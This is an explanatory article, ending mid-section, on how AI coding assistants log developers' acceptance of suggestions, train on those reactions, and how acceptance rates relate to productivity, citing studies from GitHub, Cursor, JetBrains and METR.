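# Acceptance-rate feedback loops in AI code completion and coding assistants

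## How coding assistants record what developers do with their code

An AI coding assistant writes or changes source code for a software developer. Widely used ones include GitHub Copilot (from Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub), Cursor (a code editor built around AI models), and Claude Code (from the AI company Anthropic). Each runs on a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text and code to predict what comes next.

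When an assistant suggests code, the developer may accept it, ignore it, edit it, or accept it and delete it ten minutes later. The company behind the assistant can log these reactions cheaply and in enormous numbers. It can use them to judge whether a new model is better than the old one, and to train the next model to write more of what developers accepted. Developers then react to that model's suggestions, creating a feedback loop. In a slower loop, developers save accepted code in repositories (project folders with their history), and companies later train models on the contents of many repositories.

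Both loops depend on a judgement that may be hasty, since developers often accept a suggestion before anyone has run it. Training on such judgements could produce models that write better code, or only code that developers are more willing to accept.

### Three ways of working

The simplest kind of help is a completion, which is code that the assistant proposes at the cursor. Suppose a developer types the first line of a function, `def is_leap_year(year):`, and the assistant shows the rest, `return year % 4 == 0`, in grey. If she keeps typing, the suggestion disappears. If she presses Tab, the line becomes part of her file and the log records an acceptance, whether or not the code is correct. This line gives the right answer for 2024 but the wrong one for 1900, which was not a leap year.

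*Measuring GitHub Copilot's Impact on Productivity*, a study of people who used Copilot during its free preview in early 2022, lists the events that the software logged. An "opportunity" is logged when the editor determines that a completion might be appropriate, for instance because the cursor is not in the middle of a word. The software also logs when a completion is "shown" and when it is "accepted", along with the number of characters accepted. It checks the accepted text after 30, 120, 300 and 600 seconds and records whether it is unchanged or "mostly unchanged", which means that the edit distance (the number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements between the two versions) is below 33%. The list has no event for a rejection, so a dismissed completion is recorded only as shown and not accepted. These events therefore don't distinguish a developer who read the suggestion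 and then typed her own version of it from one who never glanced at it.

A next-edit suggestion proposes a change to existing code, either near the cursor or farther away. For example, if a developer renames `price` to `net_price` in the first line of a function, the assistant can mark the old name where it still appears three lines below and offer to change it. In Copilot, the developer can accept the suggestion with Tab or reject it with Escape, and GitHub tracks how often developers see, accept and hide these suggestions. Hiding a suggestion takes a deliberate action, so it is probably a clearer sign of annoyance than ignoring an unwanted completion.

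A developer gives a coding agent a whole task, such as "the export test fails on Windows, please fix it", and the agent reads the test, searches the project, runs some commands and edits two files. No single key press shows what she thinks of the result. She may leave the edits alone, undo one of them, or write back that the fix has broken something else. According to *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, Cursor tracks whether edits by its agent model, Composer, persist in the codebase and whether the user sends a dissatisfied follow-up message.

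Later events come from the tools that teams use to manage code. When the developer is satisfied with her changes, she commits them, which saves them to the repository's history. In many projects she must also open a pull request, a proposed change that someone reviews and either merges into the main code or closes without merging. Some agents can open pull requests themselves, as GitHub documents for Copilot's cloud agent. A merge may come days after the edit, and the person who decides whether to merge may never have seen the agent at work.

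### The basic measures

Companies and researchers turn these events into rates. In a hypothetical week, a completion model had 1,000 opportunities to make a suggestion. It showed 400 suggestions, developers accepted 100, and 70 of those were still unchanged ten minutes later. In the same week, an agent opened 50 pull requests. Reviewers merged 30 and closed 10 without merging them, and the other 10 are still open.

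| Measure | Definition | In the invented week |
|---|---|---|
| Shown rate | suggestions shown, divided by occasions on which the assistant could have shown one | 400 of 1,000, or 40% |
| Acceptance rate | suggestions accepted, divided by suggestions shown | 100 of 400, or 25% |
| Retention | accepted code still in place after a stated time, divided by accepted code | 70 of 100, or 70% |
| Merge rate, closed base | pull requests merged, divided by all those closed, merged or not | 30 of 40, or 75% |
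| Merge rate, opened base | pull requests merged, divided by all those opened | 30 of 50, or 60% |

The retention rate depends on the base and the unit used to calculate it. The 70 surviving completions are 70% of what developers accepted, 17.5% of what they saw and 7% of the occasions. *The road to better completions*, GitHub's account of a newer Copilot model, uses "accepted and retained characters" as one of its headline measures, which gives a twenty-line block far more weight than a closing bracket. The rate also depends on when retention is checked. A check at ten minutes catches code that the developer deletes as soon as it fails to run, but misses a leap-year bug that someone finds the following spring.

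Comparing acceptance rates between products is risky for similar reasons. Copilot's rate in the 2022 data was 27%, while the reported rate for IntelliCode Compose, an earlier system, was 10%. *Measuring GitHub Copilot's Impact on Productivity* attributes the gap to differences in the kind of completion offered, or perhaps in the user interface.

### How a reaction becomes training

Reinforcement learning is the main technique for training a model on reactions like these. The model produces an output, and the training procedure assigns it a number, called the reward. The procedure then adjusts the model slightly to make outputs with high rewards more likely and outputs with low rewards less likely, and repeats this many times. The outputs have to vary a little, because identical outputs would leave nothing to compare. In a simple version for code completion, an accepted suggestion might earn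 a positive reward, an ignored one a negative reward, and showing nothing a reward of zero. The reward doesn't depend on why the developer pressed Tab, so training pushes the model towards whatever the accepted suggestions had in common. That may be correctness, or it may be something that merely goes along with correctness, such as brevity or a familiar style.

The reward can come from another model instead of from users. GitHub trained its next-edit model with rewards from a large reasoning model that scored each proposed edit against written criteria. Developers' reactions influenced the result later, when GitHub chose which model to release.

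### The fast loop

In the fast loop, when a developer accepts the leap-year line, the editor software sends a record of the acceptance to the company's servers, along with the suggestion and some of the surrounding code if the terms of service allow. The company combines this record with millions of others. It may then convert each reaction into a reward, or use the reactions as a filter. A filter can keep accepted suggestions as training examples or hold back the kinds of suggestions developers rarely accept. The company may instead run an A/B test, in which two models serve different requests at the same time and the company compares their acceptance rates. In each case, a new model reaches users, and their reactions to it start the next round.

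The pace varies widely. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) reports that a round for Cursor's completion and next-edit model takes about two hours. GitHub launched its next-edit model one February and released updates that April, May and November. Over the summer it tested nearly thirty candidates, but none was good enough to replace the May model. In the final stage of testing, GitHub sends a small percentage of real requests to the most promising candidates and compares how often developers accept and hide the suggestions, and how long they wait for them. Choosing models this way should favour the same traits as rewarding acceptance directly, but more coarsely, because GitHub gets one overall result per model instead of one per suggestion.

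Nearly all the public evidence on the fast loop comes from the companies that run it. GitHub wrote in 2026 that over the past year it had begun to train on interaction data from Microsoft employees, and that this had brought "meaningful improvements, including increased acceptance rates in multiple languages". GitHub was saying fairly directly that the loop works as intended, but it gave no figures, and the only improvement it named was higher acceptance rates, which don't show whether the accepted code was any better.

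### The slow loop

The same line of code can also reach a company through a public repository. The developer commits her file and uploads it to the repository, where anyone may copy it. Some months later, a company collects code from many repositories, removes duplicates, filters the rest and trains a model on it. The training data now includes the faulty leap-year function, which makes the new model slightly more likely to suggest it to someone else.

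GitHub put its newer Copilot completion model through mid-training, a stage of further training on selected data between general pretraining and final fine-tuning. GitHub says it used a curated set of public and internal code from nearly 10 million repositories in more than 600 programming languages. Researchers have to estimate how much of such a collection came from assistants, because Git, the software that keeps the history of most repositories, records who committed a line and when but has no field for whether a person typed it.

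Repositories hold the code that survived but, unlike editor logs, very little of what developers turned down. GitHub ran into this problem when it first tried to train a next-edit model on its internal pull requests. The model tended not to edit unfinished code, often proposed nothing, and did worse than an ordinary language model without the special training. GitHub attributed this to the data, because pull requests show the final state but leave out the order of the edits, the abandoned attempts, and nearly all the cases in which the right move was to change nothing. The company then recorded editing sessions from internal volunteers, and a model trained on those did better. This helps explain why vendors want permission to record what happens in the editor when they already have so much finished code.

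### What companies may train on

Vendors generally treat individual and business accounts differently, and GitHub's rules for individuals changed in 2026. Previously, individual users could opt in to having their code used for training, while GitHub used engagement data to tune how Copilot ranked and sorted its output (GitHub, 2023). GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026), published on 25 March, reversed the default, and since 24 April 2026 the company has trained on interaction data from the Copilot Free, Pro and Pro+ plans unless the user opts out. Users who had opted out through an earlier data-collection setting remain opted out.

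GitHub's interaction data includes the suggestions a user accepted or modified, the code around the cursor, comments and documentation, file names, the structure of the repository, how the user navigates it, and thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. GitHub may share this data with affiliates such as Microsoft, but not with outside model providers. It does not train on private repositories "at rest", meaning the stored files. But when someone uses Copilot on a private project, Copilot processes parts of the code to make suggestions, and GitHub may train on those parts unless the user has opted out.

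The scheme does not cover Copilot Business and Enterprise accounts. GitHub states that its data protection agreement with these customers prohibits training on their data without their authorization.

Under GitHub's terms of service, the opt-out covers only the inputs a user gives to AI features and the outputs she gets back, from the date she opts out. GitHub and its affiliates may still train on content in public repositories under a separate licence. If a developer opts out, then accepts a completion and publishes the file in a public repository, the record of her acceptance is kept out of the training data, but the code may still be used.

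Anthropic similarly treats consumer and commercial accounts differently. Its *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* let people on Free, Pro and Max plans choose whether the company can train on their data, including their Claude Code sessions. According to Anthropic's *Data usage* page, the company trains on data from those accounts when the setting is on. Its commercial products are exempt by default, but Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* says the company may train on chats and coding sessions if a user of those products sends feedback, for instance with the thumbs-up button. Zed, a smaller code editor, instead has users opt in one conversation at a time by rating a response, and it does not store unrated conversations.

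Cursor does not train on customer data when a setting called Privacy Mode is on. When it is off, the company may train on code, prompts and editor actions, according to the September 2026 wording archived in ConductAtlas' *Cursor Data Use Privacy Overview*. Cursor's terms of service from the same month seem stricter, ruling out training unless the user has "explicitly agreed", as quoted in ConductAtlas' *Model Training Opt-Out*. The two documents are consistent if choosing to leave Privacy Mode off counts as explicit agreement, which is presumably how the company understands it. Business accounts have the mode on by default, while free and Pro users must choose for themselves, according to *Cursor*, a guide for developers at Defra, the British environment ministry.

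Data from Cursor is now used to train more than coding models. On 8 July 2026, Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI released Grok 4.5, a model for general knowledge work as well as code (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026). *SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 Undercuts Anthropic and OpenAI on Coding Agent Pricing* reports that its training data drew heavily on trillions of tokens (fragments of words or code) from Cursor usage. By late August SpaceX owned Cursor outright, and OpenAI responded by announcing in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it would stop supplying the editor with models.

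Under these terms, if business customers stay out, the reactions available for training come mostly from people on individual plans and the vendors' own staff. These users may well review code differently from a team at a bank or a hospital, though no vendor has published a comparison. The promise to exempt business accounts covers only training, not the choice between finished models. GitHub does not specify which plans supply the requests in its A/B tests, so business developers may still influence which model everyone gets.

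## What acceptance rate says about productivity

Acceptance rate became the usual measure of code completion largely because the alternatives were flawed. The older way to test a completion system was to hide a piece of finished code and see whether the system could fill the gap. This works fairly well when the hidden piece is a single method name, though it can overstate the system's accuracy. One tool for the editor Visual Studio had the right method among its top five suggestions 90% of the time in such tests, but only 70% of the time with real users. The method fails for longer completions because there are many acceptable ways to write the same ten lines. Researchers can run automatic tests on the output instead, but the test problems often come from programming competitions, which may have little in common with daily work.

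Some researchers measured how many suggestions real users accepted, either as a share of those shown or as a number per user per day. Both measures assume that a tool helps more when it contributes more code. In *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion* (2022), Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, all at GitHub, pointed out that this isn't obvious, because two short completions may not be worth more than one long one, and reading suggestions may break a developer's concentration. They compared these measures with what Copilot users reported about their own productivity.

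### The Copilot survey

This study is the source of the 27% acceptance rate for early 2022. Its later magazine version is titled *Measuring GitHub Copilot's Impact on Productivity*. The researchers emailed a survey to 17,420 people who used the free preview for their everyday programming and had agreed to receive messages. They matched 2,047 replies to usage logs, about 12% of those emailed. Respondents rated twelve statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). One was "I complete tasks faster when using GitHub Copilot", and others covered frustration, learning and code quality. Each person's productivity score was the average of their answers.

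Over four weeks, the average respondent saw 1,872 completions and accepted 504. Ten minutes after acceptance, 241 of these were unchanged, and 382 were at least mostly unchanged. Of all the measures the researchers tried, acceptance rate correlated most strongly with the productivity score. This surprised them. They had good reason to think it would matter more whether a completion stayed in the code than whether it was accepted, since a developer who accepts a wrong completion wastes time reading and deleting it.

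| Measure | Correlation with productivity score |
|---|---|
| Accepted, divided by shown | 0.24 |
| Mostly unchanged after 30 seconds, divided by shown | 0.23 |
| Unchanged after 10 minutes, divided by shown | 0.17 |
| Characters accepted per hour of work | 0.16 |
| Unchanged after 30 seconds, divided by accepted | 0.06 |
| Unchanged after 10 minutes, divided by accepted | 0.00 |

A correlation of 1 is a perfect linear match, and 0 means no linear relation. At 0.24, acceptance rate accounts for about 6% of the variation in how productive developers said they felt. Survival measures that divide by suggestions shown correlate with perceived productivity nearly as strongly, but they partly measure acceptance again, because only an accepted completion can survive. Dividing by accepted completions removes that overlap, and the correlation falls to nearly zero, so how much accepted code developers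 kept was almost unrelated to how productive they felt.

Ziegler and colleagues suggest that a completion can be a useful template even if the developer then rewrites it. Another plausible explanation is that people who like the tool both accept more of its suggestions and rate it more highly. Experience also contributes to the correlation between acceptance and reported productivity, since junior developers accepted more suggestions and reported larger gains. But the correlation held within every experience group, ranging from 0.14 to 0.27.

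The researchers in this study did not time tasks or examine the code. They acknowledge that "user-perceived productivity is also not necessarily actual productivity", and they cite an earlier experiment with 25 participants who liked Copilot but finished their tasks no faster. People who accepted more suggestions felt more productive. But all the respondents used the same model, so the study doesn't show that switching to a model whose suggestions they accepted more often would make them feel more productive.

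### Measuring output and time

Field experiments come closer to measuring what developers deliver. In *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) analysed three experiments that companies ran while deciding whether to adopt Copilot, which was then mainly an autocompletion tool. Microsoft and Accenture, a consulting and IT services firm, each gave a random group of developers access first. An unnamed large electronics manufacturer gave its teams access in random order over about six weeks. The main outcome was the number of pull requests a developer completed per week.

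Many developers ignored the offer. At Microsoft, only 8.5% of the chosen group signed up in the first two weeks, and reminder emails the following February raised that to 42.5%. The researchers therefore used the random offer to estimate the effect on those who took up Copilot because of it. In the simplest case, if the offer raises a group's output by 5% and a quarter of the group takes it up, users gained about 20% on average. This scaling also magnifies any noise in the data.

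| Company | Dates | Developers | Change in pull requests among users | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Sept 2022–Apr 2023 | 1,746 | +27.4% | 12.9 |
| Accenture | July–Dec 2023 | 320 | +17.9% | 18.7 |
| Electronics manufacturer | Sept–Oct 2023 | 3,054 | +54.0% | 42.6 |
| Combined | | 4,867 after exclusions | +26.1% | 10.3 |

The combined estimate has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 6% to 46%, and only Microsoft's result is distinguishable from zero on its own. Without the scaling, the effect of the offer at Microsoft and Accenture was under 5% and not statistically significant, according to Cui and colleagues' online appendix. An earlier Accenture experiment, which the company abandoned after laying off 42% of the participants, produced an estimate of a 39% drop, with a standard error of 37 points. Including that experiment lowers the combined gain to 21%.

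The evidence on quality is mixed. After developers started using Copilot, reviewers at Microsoft approved pull requests about 10% more often, but at Accenture the success rate of builds (attempts to compile the code) fell by 17%.

Pull requests also vary in size, and developers with an assistant might split the same work into more of them. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) raise this objection to such studies in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Cui and colleagues expect the scope of a pull request to stay fairly stable within one organisation. That addresses differences between companies, but not the possibility that Copilot itself changes how people divide their work.

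Becker and colleagues at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, avoided the problem by fixing the tasks in advance. Sixteen experienced open-source developers supplied 246 real tasks from projects they had worked on for five years on average. A simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI for each task. When allowed to, most used Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, leading models in the first half of 2025.

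Before they began, the developers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. But they took 19% longer when AI was allowed, based on the times they reported for each task, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer.

Becker and colleagues warn against extending this result to other developers or later tools, since the developers studied knew their large, old projects very well and had less to gain from help. The gap between those developers' beliefs and their recorded times is more worrying for the Copilot survey, which asked for the same kind of beliefs. The gap doesn't make the survey's correlation meaningless, because those who feel most productive may still gain the most if everyone overrates the tool by a similar amount. However, the survey has no timings to check this.

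The trial also shows some of what an acceptance rate leaves out. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's generations. (This figure isn't comparable with Copilot's 27%, because on most tasks where developers could use AI, they used Cursor's chat or agent, which can propose much larger changes than a completion.) Three quarters of them reported reading every line of AI-generated code, and 56% often had to make major changes to it. Reviewing and cleaning up AI output took about 9% of their time. One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before reverting everything and writing the code himself, and that hour counts as at most a few rejections in an acceptance rate.

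METR started a second trial in August 2025, as agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex were spreading among open-source developers. It had 57 participants and more than 800 tasks, and this time AI appeared to save time. METR (2026) estimates that tasks took 18% less time with AI for the ten developers who returned from the first trial (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for the 47 new ones (15% less to 9% more).

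METR calls this an unreliable signal and thinks the true gain is probably larger. Some developers declined to take part because they no longer wanted to work without AI, and the lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, probably kept others away. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed held back tasks they didn't want to risk having to do by hand. Others ran agents in the background while working on something else, and found it hard to report how long each task took. An outside reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, estimates a 20% speedup using values that its author deliberately set on the high side.

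METR thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but its data give only weak evidence of how much. Surveying developers is cheaper, and METR (2026) later did so, but it cautioned that respondents struggle to answer complex quantitative questions accurately.

### What predicts acceptance

In the 2022 Copilot data, acceptance rate depended on the user as well as the suggestions. American users accepted 23.5% of completions at weekends and 21.2% during working hours on weekdays, but Ziegler and colleagues found that the day itself made very little difference. People who worked mainly on weekdays had lower rates in general, and users accepted less at times when they didn't normally code.

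In *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) analyzed logs of about 66,000 suggestions that a large technology company's in-house assistant made to 113 developers on 12 projects over six months. They compared accepted and rejected suggestions on three kinds of features: the developer's recent habits, the project's recent record, and the situation at that moment, including the suggestion itself. They counted a difference only if it was statistically significant and reached a minimum size.

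Acceptance tended to be higher among developers who had accepted more suggestions in the past, and in projects where more had been accepted. It was also higher among developers who had longer pauses between suggestions, and in projects where less code came before the cursor. The length of the suggestion, its similarity to the preceding code and the time of day made no difference that met the researchers' threshold.

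Jiang and colleagues then trained a small neural network to predict, before a suggestion appeared, whether the developer would accept it. None of its twelve inputs described the suggestion's text. It was right 97% of the time on the most recent fifth of the data. The reported error rates imply that developers rejected about nine in ten suggestions in the test data, so a program that always predicted rejection would have scored about 90%. On a test set with equal numbers of accepted and rejected suggestions, the network scored 92%, compared with 50% for guessing. A company can raise its acceptance rate by using such a predictor to withhold suggestions that developers are likely to reject.

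The two most useful inputs were the editor version and the developer's past acceptance rate. Removing the version lowered accuracy on the balanced test by almost ten percentage points, and removing the past rate lowered it by about four. The company kept its model versions confidential, so the researchers used the editor version as a stand-in. It therefore probably reflected something about the quality of the suggestions. Oddly, acceptance was higher with older versions. The company's explanation is that programming libraries had changed since the code the model learned from was written. The editor version could also reflect other changes over those six months, such as a different mix of developers.

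Developers may still care what a suggestion contains, since length and similarity are crude descriptions of code that don't show whether it does what the developer wants. Jiang and colleagues note that one of the strongest predictors in earlier research was how closely a suggestion matched what the developer eventually wrote, which no system can know in advance. A history of high acceptance may reflect good suggestions as well as a willing user. In the Copilot data, acceptance was higher in JavaScript and Python than in TypeScript, perhaps because the model was more helpful in those languages. Acceptance rates in the logs differ a great deal between people and projects, but the logs aren't enough to separate the developer's effect on the rate cleanly from the code's.

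### When the rate goes up

If a company's acceptance rate climbs from 25% to 40% within a year, the model may have improved. The company may also have hired junior developers, who accept more suggestions, or started new projects with little existing code.

Changing how the assistant presents its suggestions could also raise the acceptance rate. Ziegler and colleagues give the example of cutting each suggestion in half. Suppose developers used to accept 25 of every 100 suggestions. The assistant now shows 100 first halves, and developers accept 25 of them. It then shows the 25 matching second halves, and developers accept those too. They have now accepted 50 of 125 suggestions, or 40%, but the files contain the same code as before.

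An A/B test rules out many of these explanations. Random assignment gives both models a similar mix of users and projects. If the rules for showing suggestions are also the same, a clearly higher rate for the new model is good evidence that developers are more willing to accept its suggestions. Ziegler and colleagues endorse acceptance rate for roughly this purpose, comparing small changes to a model, but not as the only criterion. They also advise breaking the results down by group, since the average can rise while suggestions get worse for people who use a less common programming language.

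A higher acceptance rate doesn't show that the code is correct or will last, and there is no sound way to convert it into hours saved. The correlation of 0.24 describes differences between people who used the same model, and the 26% gain in pull requests comes from comparing developers with and without Copilot. To find out whether the more popular of two models also makes developers faster, a company would have to set the tasks in advance, assign the models at random and time the work.

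## Deciding when to show a suggestion

An assistant could suggest code after almost every keystroke, but developers would ignore most of the suggestions. Vendors therefore use a small, fast program to predict whether a developer would want a suggestion. Running this program before the completion model avoids generating suggestions that won't be shown, while running it afterwards lets it take the suggested code into account.

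### Copilot's early filter

By 2022, Copilot had a program that decided when to request a suggestion. Thakkar reverse-engineered the extension that runs in the developer's editor and reported in *Copilot Internals* that it used a logistic regression with 11 inputs. This formula multiplies each input by a fixed weight, adds the results and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 100%. If the score was below the default threshold of 15%, the extension didn't send the request to the model, so no suggestion was generated.

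The inputs included the programming language, the time since the developer's last reaction and the last character before the cursor. An opening parenthesis raised the score and a closing one lowered it, presumably because a closing parenthesis often means the line is complete. *A Transformer-Based Approach for Smart Invocation of Automatic Code Completion* (de Moor, van Deursen and Izadi, 2024) lists the weights, and one of the largest, 0.997, is for the developer's reaction to the previous suggestion. If the extension recorded an acceptance as 1 and a rejection as 0, an acceptance multiplied the odds by about 2.7. A cursor position that scored 10% after a rejection would then score 23% after an acceptance, enough to cross the threshold.

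Nobody outside GitHub knows what the score was meant to predict, because the extension contained the weights but not the training data. Jackson and colleagues at Cursor say their "best guess" is that it predicted the chance of acceptance. Consistent with that guess, GitHub (2023) describes a small model that ran on the developer's machine and used information such as whether the developer had accepted the last suggestion. GitHub credits this model with higher acceptance rates and 4.5% fewer "unwanted suggestions", a term it doesn't define.

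De Moor, van Deursen and Izadi trained a filter with nearly the same inputs as Copilot's on data from their own completion plugin, and tested it in some of 34 developers' coding sessions. It blocked 29% of requests, but the acceptance rate was 0.62%, compared with 1.42% without a filter. The lower figure is based on only a few dozen acceptances, and the plugin differed from Copilot in many ways, so the result is weak evidence about Copilot's filter. Withholding suggestions raises the acceptance rate only if the withheld suggestions are less likely to be accepted than the ones shown.

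### Withholding what developers would reject

Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *When to Show a Suggestion?*, start from the developer's time. Reading a suggestion takes time whether or not she accepts it. If she accepts, she may need to edit the code, and if she rejects it, she has to write the code herself. Showing the suggestion saves time on average only if the chance of acceptance is above

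(reading time + waiting time) ÷ (writing time − editing time).

Suppose a suggestion appears instantly and takes 3 seconds to read. The code would take 20 seconds to write by hand, or 5 seconds to fix after accepting. The threshold for showing the suggestion is then an acceptance probability of 3 ÷ (20 − 5), or 20%.

In practice, Mozannar and colleagues couldn't estimate these times well. Their best model of reading time explained only 13% of its variation, so they predicted each suggestion's chance of acceptance and hid those whose chance fell below a fixed threshold.

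"When to Show a Suggestion?" describes a two-stage method for deciding whether to display a Copilot suggestion. The first model predicts whether the developer will accept a suggestion, using the code so far and the recent session, including the developer's last five actions. If the prediction is confident enough, the system decides whether to show a suggestion without first generating one. Otherwise, Copilot generates the suggestion, and a second model also uses its length, its text and Copilot's confidence in it. Both models were trained on logs from 535 Microsoft programmers who wrote Python over two weeks and saw about 169,000 suggestions. Each suggestion was labeled as accepted or rejected, and continuing to type counted as rejection.

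The researchers tested the method on logs they had held back from training, where developers had accepted 22.5% of suggestions. A cautious setting hid 25.3% of the suggestions, and developers had in fact rejected 94.7% of those. A more aggressive setting hid 52.9%, of which developers had rejected 91.3%. For every 1,000 suggestions, this works out as follows:

| Setting | Shown | Accepted | Acceptance rate |
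|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 1,000 | 225 | 22.5% |
| Cautious | 747 | 212 | 28.3% |
| Aggressive | 471 | 179 | 38.0% |

The aggressive setting raises the acceptance rate by more than 15 points, but developers accept a fifth fewer suggestions. (Mozannar and colleagues give 45.6% for this setting and expect that to be an overestimate. Their formula treats the wrongly hidden suggestions as a share of the accepted ones, when they are a share of all suggestions.)

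No developer used the filter in this test. The calculation assumes that hiding one suggestion doesn't affect what happens afterwards, but developers who see fewer suggestions may well read the remaining ones more carefully. The logs also don't record what the developer was doing at the time. In a smaller study, 21 programmers labelled recordings of their own work with states such as thinking or reading documentation. Adding these labels raised the accuracy of acceptance predictions from 62% to 84%.

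Mozannar and colleagues also tried using predicted acceptance to choose which suggestion to show. They took 164 Python problems with known solutions and used a model to select the opening portion of each solution most likely to be accepted, from the first token up to the whole solution. When the prompt already contained some of the solution, the selected portion ended within the first fifth of the text for more than 60 problems, and was a single token for at least 40. A short opening is less likely to contain a mistake, so it is easier to accept. GitHub had tuned the original Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate, and later concluded that this could favour "a high volume of simple and short suggestions".

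### JetBrains' control models

JetBrains, which makes code editors, has tested its filters on real users. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (de Moor, Hrynevich and colleagues, 2026) describes a "trigger" that decides whether to call the completion model and a "filter" that decides whether to show the result. JetBrains had many completions it could cut, since only 31% of those generated were shown and users accepted only 31% of those shown.

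The trigger and the filter are both collections of small decision trees. The trigger uses 120 inputs, such as typing speed, and the filter uses several hundred more that describe the completion and how the model produced it. Accepted completions are labeled positive, and ignored or dismissed ones negative. An earlier filter, described in JetBrains' *AI code completion less is more* (2025), used finer labels, so an accepted suggestion counted for less the more the user changed it afterwards.

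JetBrains ran A/B tests with and without each program. In the trigger test, both groups also had a filter. The table shows relative changes, and an asterisk marks those that were not statistically significant.

| | Filter, Java | Filter, Python | Filter, Kotlin | Trigger, Kotlin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users, both groups | 278 | 205 | 157 | 3,511 |
| Acceptance rate | +46.5% | +32.9% | +47.6% | +2.7% |
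| Explicit cancellations, divided by shown | −36.7% | −15.5%* | −35.0%* | −4.5% |
| Share of code written by completion | −9.6%* | −14.0%* | −13.9%* | −2.4% |

The filter clearly raised the acceptance rate of the suggestions shown. The share of code written by completion fell in all three languages, but the groups were too small to rule out chance. The trigger's much smaller reduction was statistically significant because that test had thousands of users. JetBrains had reported in 2025 that its earlier filter raised acceptance by about 50% while the share of code written by completion held steady, so the loss isn't inevitable. Some of the filter's effect comes from fixed rules that JetBrains applied alongside it, such as hiding code that doesn't compile.

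JetBrains set the trigger to block about 20% of requests, but the number of completions generated per user fell by only 13.8%. De Moor and colleagues think users changed how they worked, which created more occasions for a suggestion. Tests on old logs, like the one by Mozannar and colleagues, can't capture such changes in behavior.

### A higher rate from the same number of acceptances

GitHub published A/B results for three releases of its next-edit model, each compared with the version then in use. With the May 2025 release, the shown rate fell 18.8% and the acceptance rate rose 23.2%, so the number of accepted suggestions per occasion was almost unchanged (0.812 × 1.232 ≈ 1).

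| Release | Shown rate | Acceptance rate | Hide rate | Accepted per occasion (calculated) | Hidden per occasion (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | +17.9% | +10.0% | −17.5% | +30% | −3% |
| May | −18.8% | +23.2% | −20.0% | 0% | −35% |
| November | −24.5% | +26.5% | −25.6% | −4% | −44% |

This assumes that GitHub's figures are relative changes, that the acceptance and hide rates are percentages of suggestions shown, and that an occasion is defined the same way for both models. GitHub doesn't report the length of the accepted edits, so developers may have accepted slightly fewer suggestions in November but received more code.

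The April model improved on every measure, but developers then complained of too many suggestions, so GitHub made the May model less eager. Developers accepted as many suggestions as before and hid about a third fewer. This was a real improvement, but a headline of "23% higher acceptance" would wrongly suggest that developers had accepted more suggestions.

Withholding suggestions can also raise the acceptance rate by only a limited amount. Even a perfect filter, which would hide only suggestions that developers were going to reject, would leave the number of acceptances unchanged. Hiding 18.8% of suggestions this way would raise the acceptance rate by 23%, the increase GitHub measured in May. GitHub says it also improved the suggestions, so the May model may have hidden some that developers would have accepted and made up for them with better ones elsewhere.

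The same limit casts doubt on a larger reported gain. *Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions using Developer Behavioral Telemetry to Optimize LLM-Assisted Programming* (2025) reports that a filter based on typing speed and similar signals raised acceptance from 18.4% to 34.2% while blocking 35% of calls to the model. Even if every blocked suggestion would have been rejected, the filter could have raised acceptance to only about 28%. Something else must have changed during the four months of use, perhaps the developers' habits or the kind of work they were doing.

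### Fewer interruptions, fewer labels

The main argument for showing fewer suggestions is that unwanted ones break a developer's concentration. According to *Building Long-Distance Next Edit Suggestions* (Duvvur, Mittal and Simmonds, 2026), a needless suggestion to jump elsewhere in a file also makes the developer less likely to trust the next one. A single bad suggestion may waste very little time. In *Sequential Decision-Making for Inline Text Autocomplete* (Chitnis, Yang and Geramifard, 2024), nine people typed ordinary sentences, and looking at a wrong suggestion slowed them by about 50 milliseconds, compared with 10 for a correct one. However, a block of code takes far longer to check than a word, and these timings don't measure annoyance. Some of GitHub's users asked for a more assertive tool, so no single frequency suits everyone.

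Duvvur and colleagues first extended Copilot's next-edit suggestions to distant parts of the file. In an A/B test, the amount of code written through these suggestions rose by 23%, but developers rejected the distant suggestions more often than the nearby ones. GitHub then trained the part of the system that chooses the location to withhold suggestions more often. This increased the amount of code written while reducing rejections, although GitHub gave no figures for the second step.

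Withholding suggestions also limits the data available for training, because developers can't react to suggestions they never see. Copilot's 2022 filter gave Markdown, a document format, the lowest weight of any language. If a later model had become much better at Markdown, the logs would have contained few examples of the improvement, and a filter trained on those logs might have kept withholding Markdown suggestions.

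De Moor and colleagues at JetBrains turn off existing filters to collect unbiased labels for new ones. This makes the product noticeably worse for the affected users, so the team collects less data. A less disruptive option would be to show a small random sample of the suggestions the filter would withhold. For distant edits, GitHub rewarded the location model for predicting where the developer moved her cursor next, a label that didn't depend on showing a suggestion. Cursor avoids a separate filter by building the acceptance threshold into the reward for its completion model.

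### Characters per opportunity

A company that wants to count the suggestions it withheld needs a different denominator. Codeium, a coding assistant later renamed Windsurf, proposed characters per opportunity. Almost any action in the editor, such as typing or deleting a character, counts as an opportunity. Nick, in *The Golden Metrics*, defines the measure as

attempt rate × feedback rate × acceptance rate × tokens per acceptance × characters per token.

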